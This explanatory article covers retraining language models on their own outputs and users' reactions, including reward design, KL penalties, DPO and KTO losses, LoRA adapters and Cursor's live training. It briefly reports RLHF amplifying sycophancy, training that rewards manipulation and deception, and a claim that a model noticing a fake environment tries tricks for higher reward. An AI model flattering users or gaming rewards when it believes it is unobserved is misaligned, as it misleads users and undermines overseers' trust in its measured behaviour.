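# Feedback loops from retraining AI models on their own outputs and their users' signals

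## What the loop is and the terms needed to follow it

When people use a language model, their questions, its answers and their reactions can all be recorded. Some developers train the next version of the model on that record and release it to the same people, whose reactions become part of the next record. This creates a feedback loop, a cycle in which a model's outputs shape the data used to train its next version. Data from the loop therefore depend on how the model behaves, unlike books and web pages written before the model existed.

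The effect also occurs in systems other than chatbots. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses "performativity" to describe predictions that influence the data they are about, and notes that this influence can make a prediction come true or fail. A video gains viewers because a site ranks it highly, while a recommended road becomes congested because drivers follow the recommendation. Retraining on the results may therefore reinforce a model's errors or expose them.

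### One round

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) built a loop simple enough to follow step by step. An assistant shops for one simulated user by day and trains at night. For example, the user might want black running shoes for under sixty dollars.

The assistant has two parts, a base model and an adapter. The base model is a general-purpose language model small enough to run on a phone. Its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) stay frozen throughout. The adapter is a small set of added weights that holds everything the assistant learns. This one is of a common type called LoRA. The round begins when the developer *deploys* the assistant (puts it to work). The assistant then searches the shop, picks a pair of shoes and buys it.

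The system then *logs* the request, the steps the assistant took and the user's response. Anything in the log that suggests what the user thought of the output is a user signal. The signal is explicit if the user states an opinion ("perfect", a thumbs-down) and implicit if the opinion has to be inferred from behaviour, as when someone rephrases a request. Kongsilp's assistant adds thirty attempts to the log each day.

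The third step is to convert the log into training data, which requires deciding which of the thirty attempts the model should imitate. In one of Kongsilp's set-ups, a second, frozen model reads the request, the user's next move and the user's words, and answers yes, no or unclear. If the user responds to the shoe purchase with "Perfect", the purchase becomes a training example. If the user says "Fine, next", the example counts half as much, and if the user says "hmm", the purchase isn't used. If the user rejects the purchase, the model tries once more. If the user approves of the second attempt, it also becomes a training example, and the two attempts form a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same prompt with one marked as better.

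At night the system *trains* the adapter on the lessons. This is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a comparatively small set of examples. It makes outputs like those in the examples more probable. Kongsilp allowed at most forty updates a night and mixed in recent lessons from earlier days so that the new lessons would not overwrite them.

In the morning, the system *redeploys* the assistant with its new adapter. When the user asks for a raincoat, yesterday's "perfect" has partly shaped the assistant that searches for it. Kongsilp ran this loop for between two weeks and a year.

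Commercial rounds follow the same pattern and can be much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes one at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. The system collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with its coding model, Composer, distils them into a training signal, adjusts all the model's weights and runs the result through a set of tests. If the tests show no significant regression, the new version is released about five hours after the round began. Kongsilp also tested the assistant on held-out tasks, but only to measure its performance, and the new adapter went into use whatever the score.

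### Reward, on-policy data, the KL penalty and sycophancy

Cursor's training signal is a reward, a number assigned to each of the model's actions. Training makes actions with high rewards more likely and actions with low rewards less likely. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give an example from Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Suppose the designers want a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. This is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows nothing below that threshold, even though no one programmed the rule. When designers lack a direct judgment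 of every output, they often train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how well an output will be received, and use its score instead.

The mathematics behind this kind of training assumes on-policy data, meaning data generated by the same version of the model that is being trained. (In this field, a model that chooses actions is called a "policy".) Once an update changes the model, the data already logged comes from an older version. The only way to get fresh data from real users is to deploy the new version, so the teams try to do this quickly. For Tab, rolling out a version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The Composer team warns that stale data makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

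Left alone, a reward can pull a model a long way from where it started. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a chosen earlier model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the standard objective as

expected reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ base model),

where KL measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities and β sets how hard training pushes: the larger β, the cheaper it is to move. (The "base model" of the formula is whichever fixed model the penalty refers to.) The best solution has a simple form. Take the base model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(β × reward), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

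For example, say a user insists on a wrong date for a treaty. The base model corrects the date 80% of the time and goes along with it 20% of the time, and the reward for going along is one point higher. With β = 1, training raises the rate of going along from 20% to about 40%. If the reward stays the same, later rounds depend on which model the penalty measures distance from. If it is always the original model, the rate remains at about 40%. If it is the model from the previous round, the multiplication repeats each round and the rate climbs to about 65% and then 83%. Amplification is this round-to-round growth of a tendency beyond its strength in the original model. Drift is the broader term for any unintended change that builds up over rounds.

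Going along with the wrong date is also sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy by how often a model endorses something false that the user has stated or implied in the prompt. Their definition excludes errors that come only from ignorance, such as getting the date wrong with no hint from the user.

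### Outputs and reactions

In each round, the model gets back its own output and the user's reaction. The output in this example is the assistant's record of buying the shoes, which the adapter trains on at night. In most designs, the reaction comes back only as a label that determines whether the model trains on that record and with what weight. A loop can also run without the user's reaction. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which a model generates data, selects from it, trains on the selection and evaluates the result without continuing human supervision.

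An early experiment shows that training on users' signals can improve a model while training on its own outputs can make it worse. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding" chatbot for small talk that estimated from each of its partner's replies whether the partner was content. If so, that reply became a new example to imitate. If not, the bot asked what it should have said instead and trained on predicting the answer. After training on 20,000 examples of people talking to each other, the bot picked the right reply out of twenty candidates 30.3% of the time. Adding 120,000 examples drawn from users' replies and corrections raised the score to 39.7%. Adding about 32,000 of the bot's own replies instead, keeping only those that seemed to have pleased the user, lowered it to 22.7%. Without that filter, it fell to 19.3%.

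The filter helped a little, but the bot's own words still did harm. The bot was a very small model by later standards, and better replies might have done less damage. Imitating the user worked, but today's assistants mostly can't use that method. It suits small talk because both sides play the same part, whereas an assistant that imitated a shoe store's customers would learn to order shoes instead of taking orders. The main text an assistant can learn from is therefore its own, so training depends heavily on the label.

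### What the log leaves out

Whoever supplies the label, it covers only what the model did. The user's "perfect" refers to the shoes the assistant bought, and the log doesn't record the better pair further down the page. In the Tab example, a suggestion that never appears scores zero because nobody can accept or reject it. If the model was wrong to withhold it, there is no rejection to reveal the mistake.

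Researchers first worked out the consequences in predictive policing, where software sends patrols to the districts with the most recorded crime. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated one such product, PredPol, on data from Oakland and found that it kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true rate of drug crime. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained why in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), using an urn of coloured balls in which each colour stands for a district. Every day a ball drawn at random determines where the only officer goes, and if the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. If the crime rate is 10% in one district and 11% in the other, every patrol eventually goes to the second district. If the rates are identical, the patrols settle into a split that depends on chance and the starting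 counts, so the results don't reveal that the districts are alike.

The runaway loop in this model does not require prejudiced officers or false reports. Ensign and colleagues assumed that patrols find crime at its true rate wherever they go, which they call a generous assumption, and the loop still occurred. Adding crimes that residents report, which do not depend on where the police are, reduced the error but did not remove it. In the model, correcting for exposure did remove it. If a district gets 90% of the patrols, the correction discards 90% of the crimes that patrols discover there. This requires knowing what share of patrols each district received, and the researchers caution that it may fail where recorded crime is a skewed measure of actual crime.

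Recommender systems choose the videos, articles or products a site displays. Unlike districts, their users may also change. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user with some initial interest in each of 100 items, displayed five at a time. The user's interest in a displayed item shifted slightly depending on whether they clicked on it. Over 5,000 steps, four of the five recommenders quickly narrowed the display to a handful of items. The fifth chose items at random, and the user's interests still drifted, but slowly. The best remedies were continual random exploration and a catalogue that keeps growing.

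Jiang and colleagues built the simulation so that interests run to extremes, and they acknowledge that studies of real audiences conflict. They show only that if exposure increases interest, a system that learns from clicks speeds up the move to extremes, and a more accurate system can speed it up more.

### From recommenders to chatbots

Meta brought the cycle to a large language model in public. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot open to adults in the United States. Users could give each of its messages a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and choose a reason for a thumbs-down from a menu. Meta planned to retrain the model in large batches instead of continuously. Mindful of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that hostile users had set out to corrupt, the team tested ways of detecting such users before training on their input. Users liked about 4% of the largest version's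 messages and disliked about 3%, so more than nine in ten received no explicit signal.

A year later, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) described the successor model and reported that the public deployment had yielded more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. The experiments used about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months, and the team found that about 30% of participants had been adversarial or abusive. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the new model's responses as good, compared with 85.3% of the old model's. The improvement did not come from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, because the team also paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the messages and trained its reward model on both. The study also covered only one round of retraining, so it gives little evidence about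 what happens over many rounds.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) wrote in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that companies normally deploy recommender systems, collect users' reactions and retrain the systems on them, and that similar commercial incentives would probably push language models the same way.

There are roughly three views on where the loop leads. Developers such as Jackson and colleagues at Cursor think the signals of real users doing real work are the best training data available, because no simulation reproduces the user. Williams and colleagues think training on such signals rewards whatever wins approval, which is not the same as quality and can include manipulation. Hardt thinks the loop stabilizes as long as some of the data comes from outside the model's influence and training limits that influence.

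## How logged signals become training data for an adapter

Training an adapter on users' reactions requires first turning them into training examples. These examples come in only a few formats, and each keeps just part of what the user expressed.

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for an email telling the landlord that the boiler is broken and must work again by Friday. The assistant writes eight polite sentences. The tenant replies "Too long, two sentences please" and gets a two-sentence version, then types "Thanks, that works", copies the text and closes the window. The tenant never clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The log contains two outputs, a complaint, a thank-you and a copy action, followed by no further activity, and the developer has to decide how much weight to give each of these in training.

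### Raw signals

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings need the least interpretation, but users seldom give them. Meta's BlenderBot 3 received one on about 7% of its messages. Questionnaire answers are even scarcer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. It asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video, allows "uncertain" as an answer, and appears only after seven seconds or half the video. Kuaishou shows it on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of viewers click on it, so less than one view in 10,000 yields an answer. Clicks and watch time are far more plentiful, but Li and colleagues regard them as noisy proxies for satisfaction.

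Code editors have a denser signal, because the programmer either takes each suggestion or doesn't. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an editor plugin that reports "accepted" if the programmer presses Tab. If ten seconds pass without a Tab, or the programmer edits something else, it reports "not accepted". So a programmer who spent the ten seconds reading the suggestion produces the same label as one who disliked it.

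What users do after accepting code is also informative. Cursor's developers have discussed whether accepted code "sticks around", according to a summary by ZenML. A daily.dev summary of the company's work on Composer says that the company measures, among other things, whether edits last and whether users send dissatisfied follow-up messages. A lasting edit suggests the code was useful, but it may also mean that nobody has looked at it since.

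### Grading follow-up messages

Most of the information in a chatbot's log is in what the user types after each answer. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted labels from such messages in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They first had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages. It classified about 82% as expressing no opinion of the previous answer, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The researchers then read a sample by hand and found that 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

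For the full data set they used a scale of five levels:

1. Rejection ("This is wrong.")
2. Correction ("I asked for Python, not C++.")
3. Neutral or unclear ("Okay, next question.")
4. Positive engagement ("That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?")
5. Clear satisfaction ("Perfect answer.")

The labelling model reads the user's earlier message, the assistant's answer and the user's latest message, and picks a level. Peng and colleagues told it to require strong evidence and to choose neutral when in doubt. They then dropped the neutral cases, leaving about 186,000 labelled answers, and renumbered the remaining levels from 1 to 4.

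On this scale, the tenant's complaint would probably count as a correction and the thanks as clear satisfaction. If a message is unclear, the labelling instructions let the labelling model judge the assistant's answer for itself, marking a good one as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. Such a label records the labelling model's opinion rather than the user's, and nothing in the label shows whose opinion it is.

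The team then made two corrections. Because positive labels were so rare, one was to relabel neutral messages as positive if they came within two turns of a positive message on a similar topic. This added about 12,310 examples, increasing the positive set by 29%. The support for this step is thin, since it rests on a check of twenty cases, 90% of which fitted the assumption behind it. Silence about an answer can therefore count as rejection in RLinf's plugin and as approval in these relabelled cases, while most of WildReward counts it as neither.

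The other correction concerned users who complained because ChatGPT had rightly refused a dangerous request. It changed only about 572 labels, fewer than one in 300. On test cases with dangerous requests, the smaller of the two models trained on the data preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the correction and 28.5% without it. On harmless requests, the correction reduced the model's preference for a helpful answer over a refusal from 97.0% to 72.0%.

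### Turning a complaint into a pair

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also used WildChat, but to build preference pairs. GPT-4 checked conversations for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude and praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as requests for revision and reports of factual errors. It found a signal in about 12.8% of 148,715 conversations, with 13,582 showing dissatisfaction and 5,447 showing satisfaction. Its agreement with human annotators on dissatisfaction was only moderate.

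A complaint shows which answer was bad but doesn't include a better one, so the team had to create one. GPT-4 first summarised what the user wanted, for example "concise and direct answers". The conversation up to the disappointing answer became the prompt, and that answer became the rejected half of the pair. GPT-4 then wrote the preferred half, which the user never saw, using the summary and a reminder to be safe as its instructions.

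In a second version of the data, the model being trained wrote both answers in each pair, the rejected one without the summary and the preferred one with it, so the user had seen neither. Small models often failed to follow the summary, and only about half of their preferred answers fitted the user's wishes better than the rejected ones. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the pairs and discarded those in which the preferred answer wasn't the better fit.

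The results suggest that part of the improvement came from users' signals and much of the rest from GPT-4's writing. Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, won 15.4% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of technical questions, before training. It won 32.4% after training on the pairs that combined users' signals with GPT-4's answers, and 30.5% after training on pairs in which GPT-4 had written and ranked both answers with no user involved. When the trained models wrote their own pairs, the advantage from users' signals was slightly smaller for Phi 3 but much larger for Qwen 2, an Alibaba model, which rose from 24.9% to 36.1% with the signals and to 29.2% without them.

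Neither WildReward nor WildFeedback closes the loop. The users in WildChat were reacting to ChatGPT, and the researchers trained other models.

### From label to update

A training method needs a loss, a number that falls as the model does better on the examples. Let x be the prompt, y an output, and π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives to y. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability under a fixed earlier model. Several of the formulas below use the shift

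d(y) = log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

which is zero if training has not changed the output's probability, positive if the output has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely.

**Supervised training** teaches the model to imitate accepted outputs. Its loss is −w × log π(y|x), where w is the example's weight, such as the half weight for "Fine, next" in Kongsilp's loop. It is simple and stable, but it cannot learn from rejected outputs, and in most logs complaints far outnumber compliments.

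**DPO**, or direct preference optimization, uses both. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define its loss for a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻ as

−log σ(β × [d(y⁺) − d(y⁻)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how strongly training holds the model near π₀. (It works in the opposite direction from the β in Shapira and colleagues' formula, so a larger β now means less movement.) At the start both shifts are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of y⁺ while halving that of y⁻, the loss falls to about 0.63. Only the gap counts, so the loss also falls if both outputs become less likely and y⁻ drops further.

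The formula comes from the KL-penalised objective introduced earlier, whose best solution multiplies each old probability by an exponential of the reward. Solving that equation for the reward gives β × d(y) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels the constant. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore train on preferences without a separate model to estimate the reward.

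This is also why DPO can't use a single output with a thumbs-up. **KTO**, or Kahneman-Tversky optimization, replaces the missing second output with an average. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from the psychologists' finding that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In the compact form used by *SLIME* (2026), the loss is

- λ_D × [1 − σ(β(d(y) − z₀))] for an output marked good,
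- λ_U × σ(β(d(y) − z₀)) for an output marked bad.

Here z₀ is the reference point, the average shift over the model's own outputs, which equals its KL divergence from the earlier model. In practice, the training program roughly estimates z₀ by pairing each prompt in a batch with another prompt's output. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") marks count. If the model makes a good output more likely through a crude change that also shifts all its other outputs, z₀ rises too and the loss barely improves, so the reference point discourages such changes.

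The weights matter when good marks are rare. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the total weight of the good marks is between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones. Peng and colleagues' first sample had 17 complaints for every compliment, so each good mark should weigh between 17 and 25.5 times as much as a bad one. A mislabelled "thanks" would then do as much damage as at least 17 mislabelled complaints.

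KTO worked well in the researchers' tests even with little data. They trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on one output per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. Its answers beat the data set's own good answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO on full pairs, although the margins of error overlap. In another test, KTO outperformed DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. Both tests used marks from existing preference data sets, which are tidier than a live log.

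DPO and KTO also handle surprising labels differently. DPO updates the model most on pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. KTO updates it most on examples whose shift is near the reference point, and very little on those whose shift is far from it in either direction. This protects against mislabelled examples, but may also keep the model from learning difficult examples that are labelled correctly.

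When users disagree, DPO can leave a model favouring the answer it favoured before, even if most users prefer another. Suppose 60% prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A theorem from Ethayarajh and colleagues implies that, with β at 0.1, the best DPO solution still favours B if the earlier model was more than about 58 times as likely to give B as A. A KTO update with equal weights raises the probability of A relative to B.

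### The reward-model route

The older method trains a separate reward model on the labels and then uses its scores to train the language model. With preference pairs, the usual assumption is that users prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(R(y⁺) − R(y⁻)), where R is the reward model's score. Training adjusts R to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

Peng and colleagues had grades instead of pairs. Their reward model estimates three probabilities for each answer, namely that the user's reaction lies above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. Its score is

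R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3).

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. This keeps the levels in order without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes new answers and is trained on the reward model's scores for them. The reward model can score answers to prompts that no user ever reacted to, so a small set of labels, including any mistakes in it, can affect a large amount of training.

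Peng and colleagues tried a second stage that needs less compute and combines the reward model with DPO. The language model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. When the language model wrote all the answers before training began, its average score over six benchmarks rose only from 58.1 to 58.6. When it wrote fresh answers throughout training, the average reached 62.6. The run with fresh answers also used eight answers per prompt instead of four, so fresh data may not explain the entire difference.

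Developers can also skip the reward model and use a user's accept or reject as the reward, as Cursor did for Tab. GRPO, a popular algorithm, doesn't fit this set-up because it compares several answers to the same request, and a live user normally sees one. RLinf therefore used a variant of another algorithm, PPO, that can learn from single answers. The team didn't have enough real users, so it tested the method with a language model as the judge. The reported gain of 52% is therefore weak evidence of how well the method learns from people.

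| Route | What one example must contain | What it leaves unused |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | A prompt and an accepted output | Rejected outputs |
| DPO | Two outputs for one prompt, with one preferred | Single marked outputs, and how much better the preferred one was |
| KTO | One output marked good or bad | Degrees of approval, unless the developer adds weights |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Pairs or grades for the reward model, then prompts alone | The reasons behind a grade |
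| Reinforcement learning on users directly | A fresh output and a number for the user's reaction | Old logs, unless the developer reweights them |

### The tenant's emails as training data

For KTO, the tenant's conversation yields two examples. In the first, the prompt is the original request and the output is the eight-sentence email, marked bad. In the second, the prompt is the conversation up to the complaint and the output is the two-sentence email, marked good.

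The system first loses information when it reduces "Too long, two sentences please" to the label "bad". The long email had the right deadline and a suitable tone, but training makes the entire email less likely. The model can learn that length was the common fault only from many such examples. The label "good" also loses information, because it covers both "Thanks, that works" and "This is the best email I've ever read". If the tenant had copied the second email without replying, a system that reads only messages would have had no second example.

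DPO needs two outputs for the same prompt. Strictly speaking, the log has no such pair, because the assistant wrote the short email after the tenant had asked for two sentences. A developer could still pair both emails with the original request, but that would leave out the instruction that made the short email right. The model might then learn that anyone writing to a landlord wants a two-sentence email.

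Shi and colleagues' method avoids this mismatch by keeping the long email as the rejected half and having GPT-4 write a new preferred email from a summary such as "the user prefers two-sentence emails". The method discards the email that the tenant thanked the assistant for. The preferred half therefore depends on GPT-4's reading of the complaint, and if GPT-4 leaves out the Friday deadline, the tenant has no chance to correct it.

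### Correcting for what the old model chose to write

Even perfect labels cover only what the old model wrote, so Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) call such logs incomplete in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*. They also call them biased, because the logs over-represent the outputs the old system was most likely to produce.

Suppose the old model writes 90 long emails and 10 short ones, and users approve of 45 of the long ones (50%) and 8 of the short ones (80%). A new model that imitates the approved emails will still write long ones about 85% of the time (45 out of 53), even though users prefer short ones.

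The correction divides each example's weight by the probability that the old model would produce it. The 45 liked long emails then count as 45/0.9 = 50 and the 8 liked short ones as 8/0.1 = 80, which matches the true approval rates. In general, for a log of n examples, the estimated approval of a new model is

(1/n) × Σ sᵢ × π(yᵢ|xᵢ) / pᵢ,

where sᵢ is the user's reaction (1 for approval, 0 otherwise), π(yᵢ|xᵢ) is the new model's probability for the logged output, and pᵢ is the old model's. The system has to record pᵢ when it serves the answer. Ensign and colleagues' correction for police patrols rests on a similar idea.

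The method is right on average, but when pᵢ is small, any single estimate can be far off. Suppose the old model wrote short emails only 1% of the time, so 100 requests would produce about one. If the user who receives it approves, the estimated approval rate for a model that always writes short emails is 100%, and if not, it is 0%. If the 100 requests produce two short emails and both users approve, the estimate is 200%.

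This problem is worse for language models because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a new model makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely than the old one did, the answer's weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000.

The usual remedy is to cap the weights. With a cap of 10, the single approved short email from 100 requests gives an estimate of 10% instead of 100%. The estimate is steadier but too low for anything the old model rarely did. Swaminathan and Joachims also add a penalty for uncertainty, so that training favours a new model whose performance can be estimated reliably from the log. Both remedies make training safer by favouring what the old model already did often, so each round of a feedback loop favours the previous model's habits.

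No weighting can recover an output that the old model never produced. If the model always gives its most probable answer, the log will contain no data about the alternatives, no matter how long it grows. This weighting also doesn't correct for which users choose to react. That would require dividing by the probability of a reaction as well. Li and colleagues note that some researchers have done this for questionnaires.

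### What the adapter stores

Any of these losses can train either the whole model or only an adapter. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, grids of numbers that each turn one list of numbers into another. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each original matrix W₀ frozen and replace it in use with

W₀ + BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices and training changes only those two. (In practice the product is also multiplied by a constant, α/r.)

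For a matrix of 4096 by 4096, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers. At rank r = 8, B is 4096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4096, so the adapter has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. The product BA has the same dimensions as W₀, but the changes it can make are restricted, because A reduces the 4096 incoming numbers to eight and B computes the adjustment to the output from those eight. B starts at zero, so a new adapter changes nothing until training begins.

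For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, instead of 35 terabytes. In one comparison by Ethayarajh and colleagues, an adapter trained with KTO scored within a point of a fully trained Llama-3 8B on each of three benchmarks. Even a small adapter can do harm, because BA can affect every output of the model.

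An adapter also makes it easy to use the original base model as the earlier model π₀ in every round, because switching the adapter off restores that model. The standard DPO recipe leads to a different choice. Rafailov and colleagues take the outputs for their pairs from π₀, but in a loop the logged outputs come from the previous round's model, with its adapter on. A developer who follows the recipe each time will therefore use that model as π₀ and measure each round's changes against a different model. In the earlier treaty example, that choice let sycophancy grow from round to round.

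### One adapter for everyone, for a group or for each user

With a single shared adapter, everyone's reactions train the same weights, so the tenant's complaint may shorten other people's emails too. Kuaishou's video recommender uses a shared LoRA module trained on questionnaire answers. The module is meant to give those rare answers separate weights, so that the far more plentiful clicks and watch times don't overwhelm them.

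An adapter for a group, such as the customers of one property manager, limits the effect of the complaint to similar users. A private adapter limits it to the tenant, but has very little training data. Someone who received thirty answers a day and rated them as often as BlenderBot's users did would rate about two. Private adapters also require a lot of storage. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) tested a private adapter with 4.19 million numbers per user. At two bytes per number, adapters for a million users would take up more than eight terabytes.

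Much of that storage appears redundant. Sui and colleagues trained separate adapters for many users and looked for directions of change that the adapters shared. They found that 32 directions, 0.8% of those available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in the adapters of users left out of that search. By comparison, 32 random directions accounted for less than 1%.

They then built a system that learns a stock of adapter parts from one set of users and combines them for each new user based on that person's history and current request. It trains only a code of eight numbers for each new user. It outperformed private adapters on all twelve measures in a benchmark of personalised tasks. If only this code were retrained, the tenant's reactions could adjust the model only in ways already learned from other people.

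## The case for retraining on users' signals

Developers who train on users' reactions know the labels are crude. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor call their training signal noisy and need large batches of data to make progress. They use it anyway because they think simulated users and paid raters have worse faults, and because they expect real users to notice when a model cheats.

### What simulations and paid raters miss

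Coding models practise mostly in simulated environments. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes elaborate ones, in which each task runs on its own virtual machine with the product's tools and a working copy of the company's servers. These environments reproduce the programmer's computer well, but they don't include the programmer. A second language model can simulate the programmer, though Jackson and colleagues point out that the coding model then trains on the second model's errors about people.

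Ready-made test problems also differ from what people ask for. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares public benchmarks with tasks from Cursor engineers' own work sessions. The engineers' median request was 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the benchmarks, and the median solution changed 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10. The engineers' requests were much vaguer than the benchmark tasks and needed far more work, though these engineers may not be typical of Cursor's customers.

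A model may even behave differently in a simulated environment than with real users. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake and then tries tricks to get a higher reward.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), who describe a system for the Meta AI chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that paid raters apply guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may not be those of everyday users. Ratings also cost money. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that getting more ratings takes a bigger labelling budget, while conversations accumulate as people use the model. Ronak Malde, who founded the start-up Trajectory to train models on how their customers use them, says in AI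 Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026) that benchmark tasks hard enough to teach today's models anything can take a day or more each, whereas ordinary use produces successes and failures all the time.

Even a rare reaction can be informative if enough people use the product. Only about one in a thousand Meta AI messages gets a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these hearts and checked it against past trials of ten versions of the chatbot. Its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates at which users gave hearts. New users who gave hearts more often on their first day were also somewhat more likely to be active in their second week, though contentment might explain both.

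### Cursor Tab

Tab, which Cursor described in 2025, gets enough requests to support this argument. It runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Even one label per thousand requests would give over 400,000 labels a day.

Cursor wanted to reduce wrong suggestions, which distract programmers. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had used a filter for this. According to Jackson and colleagues, the programmer Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Copilot computed a score from eleven facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to decide when to make no suggestion, using a fuller version of the reward described earlier that also accounts for a suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions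 elsewhere in the code. The model can therefore use everything it has learned about code to decide whether to show a suggestion.

After Tab's retraining rounds of 1.5 to 2 hours, the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accept about as many suggestions as before but reject fewer. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79, and users would accept about 30 and reject about 49, down from 70.

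So programmers got the same amount of help with fewer interruptions. That is an improvement, and it is what the model was rewarded for. The figures don't measure whether the accepted code was better, and Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they made the comparison.

### Composer

Composer does longer jobs, such as editing several files and running commands, so a single keystroke can't show whether it did well. Its reward comes from how users respond to its work. The five-hour training rounds that Cursor described in 2026 adjust all of Composer's weights rather than an adapter on a frozen base model, so undoing a bad round means restoring an older copy of the whole model.

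Jackson and colleagues used an A/B test, in which different users get different versions, to measure how retraining on users' signals affected Composer 1.5. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

The first two gains are small. If users had sent a dissatisfied message after 100 of every 1,000 responses, a relative fall of 3.13% would reduce that to about 97. The announcement doesn't give the starting rates, the length of the test or any margin of error. Both measures are probably close to what the reward measures, so some improvement was to be expected.

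Cursor treats this training as an addition to simulated practice. Its next model, Composer 2, scored 61.3% on the company's own benchmark, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* attributes the improvement to further training on code, followed by reinforcement learning in simulated environments.

Cursor has since also used users' sessions for training in another way. It trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI on data that included trillions of tokens recording how people work with code and software tools. For Grok 4.6, Cursor used Grok 4.5 to regenerate the worked examples for fine-tuning and removed faulty ones with automatic checks. Grok 4.6 was therefore trained partly on its predecessor's outputs, which were selected using other models instead of users' signals.

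### Other live systems

Cursor's figures come from a company describing its own product, so it matters whether others find the same. The most direct test of retraining is in *AIGQ* (2026), which describes a language model that suggests search queries on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In a ten-day A/B test, the model attracted more clicks when Taobao updated it daily on users' clicks than it did without those updates. Orders rose 10.31% in a separate thirty-day test, but that test covered the entire system and so doesn't measure the effect of the loop.

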